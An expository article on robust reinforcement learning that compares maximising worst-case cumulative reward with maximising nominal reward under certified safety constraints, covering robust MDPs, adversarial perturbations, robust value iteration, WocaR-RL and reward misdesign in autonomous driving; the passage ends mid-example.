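# Robust reinforcement learning objectives: worst-case cumulative reward, or ordinary reward with safety guaranteed under attack

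## Background: rewards, attacks, safety constraints and certificates

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward over time. Engineers use the method for games, robots, self-driving cars, energy systems and the fine-tuning of language models. Robust reinforcement learning deals with interference, such as a sensor that drifts, a real robot that is heavier than the simulated one, or deliberate tampering with a camera feed.

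Researchers in robust reinforcement learning train agents toward two goals. The first is to maximize reward under the worst attack. The second is to maximize reward when there is no attack and to stay safe if one occurs. Stating either goal exactly requires formal definitions, most of which apply to both.

### The decision problem

The usual model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward for each transition and a distribution over starting states. At each time step $t$, the environment is in state $s_t$ and the agent takes action $a_t$. The environment then moves to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, and the agent receives the reward $r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. For a driverless car, the state could be the positions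 and speeds of the car and everything near it, the actions could be steering and braking, and the reward could be progress toward the destination. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for picking actions, possibly with some randomness. Running a policy produces a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions) and with it a stream of rewards. The return is the sum of that stream, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Chance enters at every step, so the agent maximises the expected return. With $r_t$ short for the reward collected at step $t$, that is:

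$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\,\right]$$

One can read $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the episode ends at each step, with no further reward. Other papers use the undiscounted sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps $T$. With either return, an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy. With the discounted return, this policy can depend on the current state alone. When there is an adversary, the best policy often has to randomise or use information from earlier steps.

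### What the agent sees and what is true

A real car has to act on a camera image or a cloud of laser reflections because it cannot observe its state directly. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this situation by giving the agent an observation $o$ that depends on the state $s$. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) considers the case where the state fully determines the observation, $o=f(s)$. The state in that paper is a short list of meaningful quantities, while the observation has vastly more dimensions, each of which means little on its own.

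Many systems pass the image straight to a neural network and treat it as the state. This works well enough for collecting reward, but it gives no way to define safety, because a collision depends on where the car and the wall actually are. Wu and colleagues therefore define a set $U$ of unsafe states over the true states rather than the images. Under this definition, a doctored image causes harm only when the agent acts on it and the true state moves into $U$. Checking safety then requires access to the true state. Wu and colleagues assume that developers have this access during training, which is plausible in a simulator or a carefully logged test programme, and that the agent loses it once deployed.

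### Where an adversary can act

The best-studied attack changes what the agent observes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues formalised a version of it in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), in which the agent sees a false state $\nu(s)$ and acts on it, but the environment moves on from the true state $s$. They give the example of a car that plans a route into a wall because its position reading is wrong. They argue that a plain POMDP cannot represent this attack because it assigns fixed probabilities to what the agent will see, whereas an attacker picks whichever error does the most damage.

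The problem would be trivial if the attacker could show the agent anything, so researchers impose a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. At step $t$, the attacker adds a change $\delta_t$ to the observation, subject to $\|\delta_t\|_p\le\varepsilon$, where the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm limits the change to each pixel, while the $\ell_2$ norm limits the square root of the summed squared changes. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that perturbations compound along a trajectory. Training with too large a budget can therefore leave the agent with an unsolvable task, while training with too small a budget produces little robustness.

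Papers also differ in what the attack budget limits, so the same number can describe quite different threats. Wu and colleagues limit the change to each observation separately. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, and Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, limit the whole sequence of changes over an episode. For example, in a 100-step episode, changing every observation by 0.1 gives a total $\ell_2$ change of $\sqrt{100\times 0.1^2}=1$. An attacker with an episode budget of 1 could do this, or could change a single observation by 1, ten times the per-step amount.

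The adversary may instead alter the agent's actions. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) describes two forms. In one, the adversary takes over with probability $\alpha$ at each step and performs the worst available action, which resembles a sudden shove. In the other, the environment receives a blend $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$ of the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$, which resembles a steady force such as unexpected weight. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler form in which the adversary adds a bounded perturbation to each action.

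Finally, the transition probabilities themselves may be wrong, for instance because engineers estimated them from a limited record of past trips. The engineers can then define an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, such as every transition model whose entries all lie within 0.05 of the estimates, and look for a policy that does well whichever model in the set is the true one. An MDP with such a set is called a robust MDP. It does not require an attacker, although writers on the subject often describe it as a game against "Nature". In Grand-Clément's basic version, Nature picks one model before the run begins and keeps it throughout.

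A guarantee against one of these adversaries usually does not carry over to another. Zhang and colleagues give a toy environment with three states in which the best ordinary policy collects no reward once an adversary makes the states look like one another, while a policy that acts at random loses nothing. The attack changes no transition probabilities, so a guarantee that covers only errors in the transition model would still hold but would not help. Conversely, a car that withstands doctored images can still skid on ice that its designers left out of the model. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) calls robustness to perturbed inputs "orthogonal" to uncertainty about the dynamics. In *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark with more than sixty tasks, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) list as one of the field's weaknesses that designers usually prepare a policy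 for a single type of disruption.

There are exceptions, but each requires a proof. Tessler and colleagues showed that the adversary who takes over with probability $\alpha$ is a special case of a robust MDP. Each such adversary is equivalent to a particular change in the transitions and rewards, so a guarantee that covers all of those changes also covers the attack.

### Nominal and worst-case return

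Let $\nu$ now stand for any complete plan of interference, whether false observations, altered actions or a choice of transition model. Let $\mathcal{N}$ be the set of plans that the budget or the uncertainty set allows, and let $\nu_0\in\mathcal{N}$ be the plan of leaving everything alone. The nominal return of a policy is $R(\pi,\nu_0)$, the expected total reward when nobody attacks and the model is right. Its worst-case return is

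$$\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{N}} R(\pi,\nu)$$

which can never exceed the nominal return, since doing nothing is one of the adversary's options.

An example of Grand-Clément's shows how much a policy's nominal and worst-case returns can differ. An agent at a junction picks one of two actions, lands in a good place or a bad one, and returns to the junction, repeatedly. It earns 1 each time it leaves the good place. In the nominal model, which the designers believe, the left action always leads to the good place. In the only other model in the uncertainty set, the right action does. With $\gamma=0.9$, always going left has a nominal return of about 4.74 and a worst-case return of zero. Tossing a coin at every visit has an expected return of about 2.37 under either model. A third policy tosses a coin only on the first visit, learns from the result which action leads to the good place, and takes that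 action from then on. Its expected return is about 4.29 under either model, and no policy has a higher worst-case return. The best worst-case policy here therefore needs both memory and randomness, and its nominal return is about 0.45 lower than that of always going left.

### Hard and budgeted safety constraints

So far, safety has entered only through any penalty for accidents in the reward. A safety constraint states the requirement separately, and a hard safety constraint forbids certain states outright. Wu and colleagues require that the agent never enter an unsafe state within the horizon, i.e. $S(\pi)\cap U=\varnothing$, where $S(\pi)$ is the set of true states that the agent passes through and $U$ is the set of unsafe states.

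Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses something softer. The designer assigns a cost $c$ to each undesirable step, adds up expected costs just as one adds up expected rewards, and caps the total at a threshold $\kappa$. This is the constrained MDP, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, take as their starting point:

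$$\max_{\pi}\ R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[\,c_0+\gamma c_1+\gamma^2 c_2+\cdots\,\big]\le\kappa$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$. This is a budgeted safety constraint. It is popular partly because it is convenient. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that cost has the same mathematical form as reward here, so existing algorithms need little alteration. But the constraint limits only the average cost, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this does not guarantee that every individual trajectory stays within the limit. If each collision costs 1 and there is no discounting, a threshold of 0.1 per trip permits a car that collides once in every ten trips, and also one that has ten collisions in a single trip out of a hundred. A hard constraint rules out both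 cars. The two kinds of constraint are equivalent only at $\kappa=0$, because costs are never negative and an average of zero therefore allows violations only with probability zero.

The chance constraint lies between them and caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that this probability can be no larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a cap on the expected number also caps the probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns this into a constraint on a sum over steps 0 to $T$. Each unsafe step adds $1-\delta/(T+1)$, each safe step subtracts $\delta/(T+1)$, and the expected total must be at most zero. Without discounting, the expected number of unsafe steps is then at most $\delta$, and so is the probability of having any. With discounting, late violations count for less and the result holds only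 approximately, with an error that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A cap on the probability does not imply the same cap on the expected number. The car with ten collisions in one trip out of a hundred satisfies a 5% limit on the probability of an accident, but it averages 0.1 collisions per trip, which exceeds a limit of 0.05 on the expected number.

Either kind of constraint can apply to the ordinary run alone or to every run an adversary could cause. When designers evaluate the constraint in the worst case over an uncertainty set, the problem becomes a robust constrained MDP. They usually evaluate the reward in the worst case too, as *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) does. The transition model that is worst for reward need not be the one that is worst for safety. *Efficient Policy Optimization in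 Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, 2025) treats this mismatch as central to the difficulty.

A certificate is a proved statement about a policy that holds for every attack within a stated budget. A certified radius is a budget up to which a property such as safety has been proved. A policy that has survived every attack tried so far may still fail against a new one designed with the defence in mind, which is why Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both turn to certificates.

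### The two objectives

Write $S(\pi,\nu)$ for the true states that policy $\pi$ passes through under interference $\nu$. The two goals are then:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\textit{Maximin:}\quad & \max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{N}} R(\pi,\nu)\\[6pt]
\textit{Separated:}\quad & \max_{\pi}\ R(\pi,\nu_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad S(\pi,\nu)\cap U=\varnothing\ \text{ for every }\nu\in\mathcal{N}
\end{aligned}
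$$

Grand-Clément states the maximin objective for uncertain transitions, and Nie and colleagues state it for perturbed actions. The separated objective follows the reasoning of Wu and colleagues, who expect attacks to be rare, but they reach it in two steps. They first write the constraint for the run without an attacker, then look for the largest $\varepsilon$ at which no attacker can make a given policy violate it. A budgeted constraint would replace the condition on $U$ with $\max_{\nu\in\mathcal{N}} C(\pi,\nu)\le\kappa$.

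In the maximin problem, the attacker affects the quantity that the agent maximises, while in the separated problem it affects only the constraint on the agent's policy. The maximin objective does not include the unsafe set $U$, so a crash under attack matters only as much as the reward function penalises it. The separated objective ignores reward under attack, so a car that rolls to the roadside when attacked and earns nothing more fully meets the requirement, provided it hits nothing on the way. The separated problem may also have no solution if the attacker's budget is so large that no policy stays safe.

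## The case for maximising worst-case cumulative reward

If the reward function accounts for everything the designers care about, including accidents, then a policy's worst-case return reflects every kind of harm that an attack can do. Suppose a power grid controller has a safety rule against overloaded lines. Under attack, it could obey the rule by cutting off every customer, and it would still meet the safety requirement of the separated objective. Under the maximin objective, the blackout would lower the controller's worst-case return, so the controller does better by keeping as much of the grid running as it can.

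The maximin objective also requires only a set of possible attacks or models, not an estimate of how often each attack happens. Averaging over attacked and unattacked runs would require those probabilities, which are hard to trust because attackers can react to them. The maximin policy's expected return is at least its worst-case value under every member of the set, including members that nobody tried in testing.

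This guarantee can carry a confidence level. Suppose engineers estimate transition probabilities from past trips and build an uncertainty set that has a 95% chance of containing the true model. They then compute the maximin policy and its worst-case return $z$. As Grand-Clément notes, the policy's true expected return is at least $z$ with a probability of 95% or more. This holds because the policy's expected return under every model in the set is at least $z$. If the set does not contain the true model, the true expected return could be lower than $z$.

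Most of the theory is two decades old. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) traces the robust treatment of uncertain transitions to Satia and Lave in 1973. The approach became practical in 2005, when *Robust Dynamic Programming* (Iyengar) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui) identified a class of uncertainty sets for which a designer can compute the best policy efficiently. Wiesemann and colleagues widened the class in 2013 and proved that the general problem is intractable. Grand-Clément's introduction of November 2026 unifies these results in one framework and proves how far the standard method extends.

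### The robust Bellman equation

Ordinary reinforcement learning rests on a recursion named after Richard Bellman. Let $v(s)$ be the highest expected return obtainable from state $s$. The agent collects one reward, lands in some state $s'$ and then faces the same kind of problem again, so

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\,\big]$$

To get a robust version, first fix the agent's policy and look at the problem from the side of Nature, the imagined opponent that picks the transition model. Suppose that Nature can choose the transition probabilities out of each state separately, taking those for state $s$ from a set $\mathcal{P}_s$. Nature then has a sequential decision problem of its own, in which its "action" in state $s$ is a choice from $\mathcal{P}_s$ and its aim is to keep the agent's return low. This is an ordinary MDP, so Bellman's recursion applies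 to it, with a minimum in place of the maximum. Now let the agent choose its best policy against this opponent. With $\pi(s,a)$ for the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the result is

$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(s,\cdot)}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_{a}\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(a,s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\,\big]$$

An uncertainty set with this structure is called s-rectangular because it contains every combination of the probabilities allowed in each state, just as a rectangle contains every combination of its horizontal and vertical coordinates. Nature fixes the probabilities for all actions in a state before the agent randomly picks one, so the agent may do better by randomising. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and two actions, the best policy takes the first action with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, or about 0.73.

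The sets of 2005 are more permissive still. In an sa-rectangular set, Nature chooses separately for every pair of state and action, from a set $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$. The minimum then moves inside the sum over actions, which becomes a weighted average of one worst-case figure per action. No average exceeds its largest member, so the agent loses nothing by always taking the single best action:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\,\big]$$

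To solve this equation, robust value iteration starts with any guess for $v$, uses it to compute the right-hand side for every state, takes the results as the new guess, and repeats.

One such update shows what the inner minimum does. A delivery company must send a van by either a mountain road or a valley road. Its current value estimates are 20 for getting through, 12 for a delay and 0 for getting stuck, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The estimated probabilities of these outcomes are the same for both roads, but the company has few records for the mountain road, so it allows a wider margin of error on each of that road's probabilities.

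| | Mountain road | Valley road |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 2 | 1 |
| Estimated chance of getting through, delay, getting stuck | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 |
| Margin on each probability | ±0.10 | ±0.02 |
| Worst allowed probabilities | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.78, 0.15, 0.07 |
| Ordinary update | 18.02 | 17.02 |
| Robust update | 16.22 | 16.66 |

For the mountain road, Nature shifts as much probability as it can from the best outcome to the worst. The expected next value falls from 17.8 to 15.8, and the robust figure is $2+0.9\times15.8=16.22$. The ordinary update picks the mountain road for its higher reward, but the robust update picks the valley road because the company knows more about it. The robust update then records 16.66 as the new value of the van's current state.

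Repeated updates always converge. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, the bracketed terms differ by at most $\gamma d$, and neither the maximum nor the minimum can make this difference larger. Each pass therefore multiplies the largest error by $\gamma$ or less. When $\gamma=0.9$, the error falls below a tenth of its starting size after 22 passes.

The recursion converges with or without rectangularity, but rectangularity ensures that it converges to the correct value. The recursion lets Nature pick the worst probabilities in each state independently, and in a rectangular set these picks always combine into a single model that belongs to the set. In other sets they may not, and the recursion then gives the agent's value against an opponent stronger than the real one. Grand-Clément proves that the recursion is correct for every reward function, starting distribution and discount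 factor only if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular once all mixtures of its members are added.

Rectangularity also protects the agent against an opponent who has studied its policy. For sa-rectangular sets and convex s-rectangular sets, the agent's return is the same whether it commits to a policy before Nature picks the worst model or picks its best policy after Nature commits to a model. A designer could therefore publish the policy without lowering its worst-case return.

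### Why the general problem is hard

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and colleagues that uses the problem of deciding whether a road network contains a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

In the proof, the towns are the states, and the agent's only action is to move on. It earns 1 each time it is in the first town and nothing elsewhere. Nature sets the transition probabilities along the existing roads, but the probabilities of arriving at each town must also sum to 1. This condition links the towns, so the set of allowed probabilities is not rectangular. To keep the return low, Nature delays the agent's visits to the first town. The condition caps the average time between visits at $n$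 steps, where $n$ is the number of towns, so the return is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. Nature can reach this minimum if and only if the network has a round trip through every town. A fast way to compute the worst-case return would therefore also be a fast way to solve the puzzle, which is NP-hard.

The agent in this proof has no decisions to make, and the uncertainty set is convex with linear constraints, so all of the difficulty comes from the links between states.

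### The charge of pessimism

Rectangularity makes the problem solvable by letting Nature choose the worst transition probabilities in each state independently. Goyal and Grand-Clement object that this is "potentially very conservative", especially when the transition probabilities in different states depend on common causes. For example, a van with worn tyres has less grip at every corner on its route, but a rectangular set also contains models in which the tyres grip at one corner and slip at the next, in whatever pattern lowers the reward most.

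The junction from the background section shows how much this can matter. With only two models in the set, the best policy learns from its first visit which action is right, and its worst-case return is about 4.29. If the set also includes every mixture of the two models, the best worst-case return drops to about 2.37, because learning is useless in the mixture where both actions reach the good place half the time. Robust value iteration gives 2.37 even for the original pair, because its inner minimum is the same with or without the mixtures. If the set is made sa-rectangular, Nature can choose for each action separately and sends both to the bad place, so every policy has a worst-case return of zero. The maximin objective then gives no reason to prefer one policy to another, unless the designer adds a rule for breaking ties.

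Links between states can matter just as much. Grand-Clément has an example that fits a street vendor who works one day, at the beach or in town with equal probability. At the beach the vendor sells ice cream and earns 1 if the day is dry and nothing if it rains. In town the vendor can stay idle and earn nothing, or sell umbrellas, which earns 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it is dry. The chance of rain, $p$, is unknown but is the same in both places. A vendor who sells umbrellas on half of the days in town has an expected income of

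$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14$$

whatever the value of $p$, since rain helps in one place as much as it hurts in the other. A rectangular set allows rain at the beach and sunshine in town, which makes this hedge worthless, and the best worst-case income is then zero.

Supporters of the maximin objective can reply that the fault lies with the set, and that designers can choose better ones. At the junction, an s-rectangular set keeps the link between the two actions and so preserves the 2.37. For links between states, Goyal and Grand-Clement proposed factor models. Each row of transition probabilities is a fixed blend of a few underlying distributions:

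$$P(s,a,\cdot)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u^{i}_{sa}\,w_i$$

The designer knows the weights $u^i_{sa}$, and Nature chooses each factor $w_i$ from its own set, independently of the other factors. An error in one factor then appears in every state that uses it. Goyal and Grand-Clement proved that a version of robust value iteration still finds the best policy, that this policy need not randomise, and that the order of play still makes no difference. In their two numerical examples, the resulting policy had a higher nominal return than the policy for an s-rectangular set and also performed better on sampled models.

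This does not contradict the proof that the recursion requires rectangular sets, because that proof allows the reward to depend on the next state. In Goyal and Grand-Clement's model, the reward depends only on the current state and the action. The worst choice for each factor is then the one that leads to the least valuable next states, and this choice is the same in every state. The link by itself therefore does not limit Nature, which would have chosen the same factor in every state anyway. The policy is less cautious because the designer has made the set smaller by reducing errors in hundreds of separate probabilities to errors in a few factors. The method does not cover the vendor's problem, because the vendor's income depends on the weather that arrives.

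This reply works well for engineers who understand the causes of their errors well enough to write down the factors, but it is weaker for everyone else. However, the rectangular assumption accurately describes an attacker whose perturbation budget limits the change to each observation separately, because that attacker can use the full budget at every step.

### How much an ordinary policy can lose

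Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how badly an ordinary policy does when its model is wrong. Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, gave a formal answer, the robustness gap theorem. They proved that there are robust MDPs with just two models in which

$$\text{worst-case return of the nominal optimum}\ \le\ \text{best worst-case return}-\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

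for a positive constant $c$. The nominal optimum is the policy that is best in the nominal model. When rewards are at most 1 per step, no policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, so the gap grows as fast as any gap could when $\gamma$ approaches 1. Panaganti and Kalathil conclude that an ordinary policy's worst case can be as bad, in order of magnitude, as that of an arbitrary policy.

The proof uses two states, home and away. At home, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or cross to away for a reward of $-100\gamma/99$. In the nominal model, it can then remain away and earn 1 at every step. In the second model, the action that earns 1 also sends the agent back home, and the nominally optimal policy crosses again. With $\gamma=0.99$, crossing gives a reward of $-1$ and the next reward is worth 0.99 after discounting, so each round trip loses 0.01. The discounted losses add up to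 about 0.5 over the whole run. The robust policy stays at home and earns 0 in both models.

This example is a weak argument for caution, because the robust policy gives up a return of 98 in the nominal model to avoid a possible loss of 0.5. The theorem concerns how fast the gap grows, and the constant in its proof is tiny (roughly 1/200). A harsher second model makes the comparison fairer. Suppose that crossing carries no penalty and leads to a place where the reward is 1 per step in the nominal model and −1 per step in the other. The nominally optimal policy then has a return of 99 in the nominal model and −99 in the other, while staying at home has a return of zero in both.

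The maximin objective is most attractive when it sacrifices almost no reward in the nominal model. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Li, Lan and Zhao, 2022) gives an example. An agent can take a sure reward of 1 immediately or walk down a long corridor to a reward worth 1.01 after discounting. In the nominal model every step succeeds, so walking is optimal. If each step instead succeeds with probability 0.99, a corridor of 100 steps is worth only 0.37, and one of 500 steps is worth less than 0.01. An error of one percentage point per step, small enough to go unnoticed in most data, can thus destroy nearly all of the reward. The robust choice is the sure reward, which gives up only 0.01 in the nominal model. Li, Lan and Zhao attribute the problem to sparse reward, which arrives only at the end of a long chain of steps, and note that many practical problems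 share this feature.

Panaganti and Kalathil also tested robust policies on two small standard problems. In the first, a gambler bets on coin flips until reaching $100 or going broke. They trained for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. As they lowered that probability in tests, the ordinary policy's success rate fell sharply, and the robust policy did consistently better. In the second, an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes. The result was similar when they made the agent slip more and sometimes replaced its action with a random one.

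Their algorithm needs samples only from the nominal simulator. It estimates the transition probabilities, builds an uncertainty set around the estimates and runs robust value iteration, so nobody has to stage an attack or collect data from a faulty system. For two of the three kinds of uncertainty set they studied, their 2022 bound on the number of samples needed exceeds the best one for ordinary reinforcement learning by a factor of about $|\mathcal{S}|/(1-\gamma)$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. With 100 states and $\gamma=0.99$, that factor is 10,000. They left open whether robust learning needs that many samples or whether a tighter proof would reduce the bound.

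### From tables of values to neural networks

Robust value iteration stores a value for every state, which is impossible when the input is a camera image. The threat is often different too, because an attacker who doctors the image leaves the transition probabilities alone. The state-adversarial MDP, which is the 2020 model of false observations by Zhang and colleagues, adapts the maximin objective to this threat. In true state $s$, the attacker can show the agent any $\tilde s$ from the set $B_\varepsilon(s)$ of inputs within the perturbation budget. If $Q(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and facing the worst attack from then on, the worst-case value of a fixed policy is

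$$V(s)=\min_{\tilde s\in B_\varepsilon(s)}Q\big(s,\pi(\tilde s)\big)$$

The attacker chooses separately in each state, as Nature does with a rectangular uncertainty set, so finding the worst attack on a fixed policy again means solving an ordinary MDP. Improving the policy is harder than in a robust MDP, where the agent can pick its best action in each state independently. Under attack, the agent's response to an image matters in every true state that the attacker could disguise as that image, so a change that helps in one state may hurt in another.

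Early defences tried to make the network's output change as little as possible when its input changes slightly. In 2022, Liang, Sun and colleagues explained in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* why this is not enough. They describe an agent with two routes home that earn the same reward when nobody attacks, but one passes close to a bomb. An agent on that route is at risk even if an attack barely changes its network's output, because a tiny deviation is enough to hit the bomb. Training on worst-case cumulative reward favours the other route.

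The obvious way to train on worst-case return was to alternate between training the agent and training an attacker, itself a reinforcement learning agent. This roughly doubled the computation and the number of samples. A poorly trained attacker could also make the agent look safer than it was. Liang and colleagues saw a hint of this when a simulated walking robot trained against a learned attacker began hopping on one leg. They suspected that the hopping was a defence tailored to that one attacker.

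WocaR-RL ("worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning") estimates worst-case value without an attacker. It first works out which actions an attacker could induce in a given state. To do this, it passes the whole set of allowed inputs through the policy network, tracking upper and lower bounds layer by layer, and returns a set $\hat A(s)$ that contains every action the network could output. The set may also include some actions that no real attack could produce.

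The next step trains a second network, the worst-attack critic, to estimate $Q$. For a recorded step in which the agent took action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, received reward $r_t$ and arrived in $s_{t+1}$, the critic's target is

$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\min_{a\in\hat A(s_{t+1})}Q(s_{t+1},a)$$

Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma=0.9$, and in the next state the critic values driving straight at 10, a slight left at 8 and a hard left at −5. If an attacker can turn "straight" into "slight left" but not "hard left", the target is $1+0.9\times8=8.2$. If the attacker can also cause a hard left, the target is −3.5. Liang and colleagues proved that repeating this update converges to the true worst-case value with the exact set of inducible actions, and to a lower bound on that value with the larger set $\hat A$. The update works on steps the agent has already recorded, including old ones, so it requires no extra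 interaction with the environment.

The critic then guides the policy. One term in the training loss raises the probability of actions with high worst-attack values, which steers the agent away from states where a single wrong move would be disastrous. Another term penalises the policy network for changing its output when its input changes within the budget, which shrinks $\hat A$. Liang and colleagues weight this penalty by the difference in value between the best and worst actions in each state. In Pong, for example, the weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and low when the choice of action hardly matters.

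In tests on a simulated walker and a simulated four-legged robot, the critic's estimates rose and fell with the reward the agents collected under the strongest attack then available. On the walker task, the method needed about half the samples and half the running time of the best earlier method, and the robot learned to lower its body instead of hopping. However, the lower bound result applies only to the exact recursion. A trained critic approximates that recursion and, for continuous actions, uses a short numerical search to find the minimum, so its output is an estimate that isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound.

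WocaR-RL also stops short of the pure maximin objective. Its full training loss for the policy is

$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\kappa_{1}L_{\text{worst}}+\kappa_{2}L_{\text{smooth}}$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary loss for reward without attacks, $L_{\text{worst}}$ is the term based on the worst-attack critic and $L_{\text{smooth}}$ is the penalty on changes in output. The designer sets $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$, and a higher $\kappa_1$ puts more weight on worst-case return relative to nominal return.

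## The case for ordinary reward with safety guaranteed under attack

WocaR-RL and the other maximin methods protect cumulative reward. In December 2022, Wu and colleagues argued that this is often the wrong thing to protect. If someone tampers with a driverless car's camera, a crash matters far more than a late arrival. They proposed the separated objective instead.

### The premises

The argument starts from the claim that attacks are "exceedingly rare". This is an empirical claim, and whether it holds depends on the system and on what counts as an attack. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026), which also requires safety under every disturbance an adversary can cause, gives the example of a driver who refuses to yield. A self-driving car in a busy city will probably meet a few such drivers every year, even if nobody tampers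 with its camera feed.

Wu and colleagues add that the policy already works well when nobody attacks, since otherwise nobody would deploy it. This claim is also empirical, but it is probably true because people choose which policies to deploy. It matters because a policy that works well has a lot of ordinary reward to lose if its designers make it more cautious.

The argument also assumes that safety matters far more than efficiency during an attack, which is a value judgement that no experiment could settle. Most people would accept it for a car with passengers, but fewer would accept it for the power grid controller that protects its lines by cutting off every customer. The argument depends heavily on this premise. Without it, the rarity of attacks would be a reason to ignore them altogether, since a crash that happens once in a million trips barely changes the average reward.

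Wu and colleagues also define safety over true states rather than camera images. This choice of definition counts against methods that treat the image as the state, but not against the maximin objective itself, because a reward function can also depend on the true state.

The remaining premise is that reward mixes safety with efficiency, so a policy can have a good worst-case return without being safe. Part of this is an empirical claim about how people write reward functions, and evidence from driving strongly supports it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions from published research. For nine of these functions, they could compare the total reward for leaving the car parked with the total for driving well until a crash halfway through the trip. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash the higher total.

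They then calculated how often a car could crash before each reward function rated driving below staying parked. Suppose that a successful trip earns 100, a parked car earns 0 and a trip with a crash earns −200. If a fraction $p$ of trips succeed, driving and parking come out equal when

$$100\,p-200\,(1-p)=0$$

so $p=2/3$. A designer who maximises this reward would rather send the car out than leave it parked as long as fewer than one trip in three ends in a crash. None of the nine published functions required safer driving than Knox and colleagues estimated for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest of them would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

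Researchers have kept working on better mixtures. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds a more careful measure of risk to a driving reward and reports fewer collisions. But in dense traffic, off-road incidents rose slightly to 12.8%, which the paper describes as a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. Someone could reasonably want a different trade-off, but would have to find it by adjusting weights.

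### Can one reward function do both jobs?

A supporter of the maximin objective can answer that designers should write better reward functions. If a successful trip earns 100, a total of about −10 million for a trip that ends in a crash would make driving worthwhile only if fewer than one trip in 100,000 ended that way. Knox and colleagues note that with penalties like this, the car may learn never to move, because it crashes often early in training. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

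Theorists have also studied whether a single reward can express every goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues) works out the conditions under which every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one reward. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives a small constrained problem where the most obvious way to merge two rewards fails.

In this problem, an agent starts on the left or on the right, and only its next step counts. It aims to maximise a main reward while keeping the expected value of a second reward at or above zero. If it starts on the right, it earns 1 of each. If it starts on the left, it can stay and earn nothing, or cross and earn 1 of the main reward and −1 of the second. When the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8, the best policy crosses in a quarter of those cases, which gives an expected second reward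 of $0.2-0.8\times0.25=0$.

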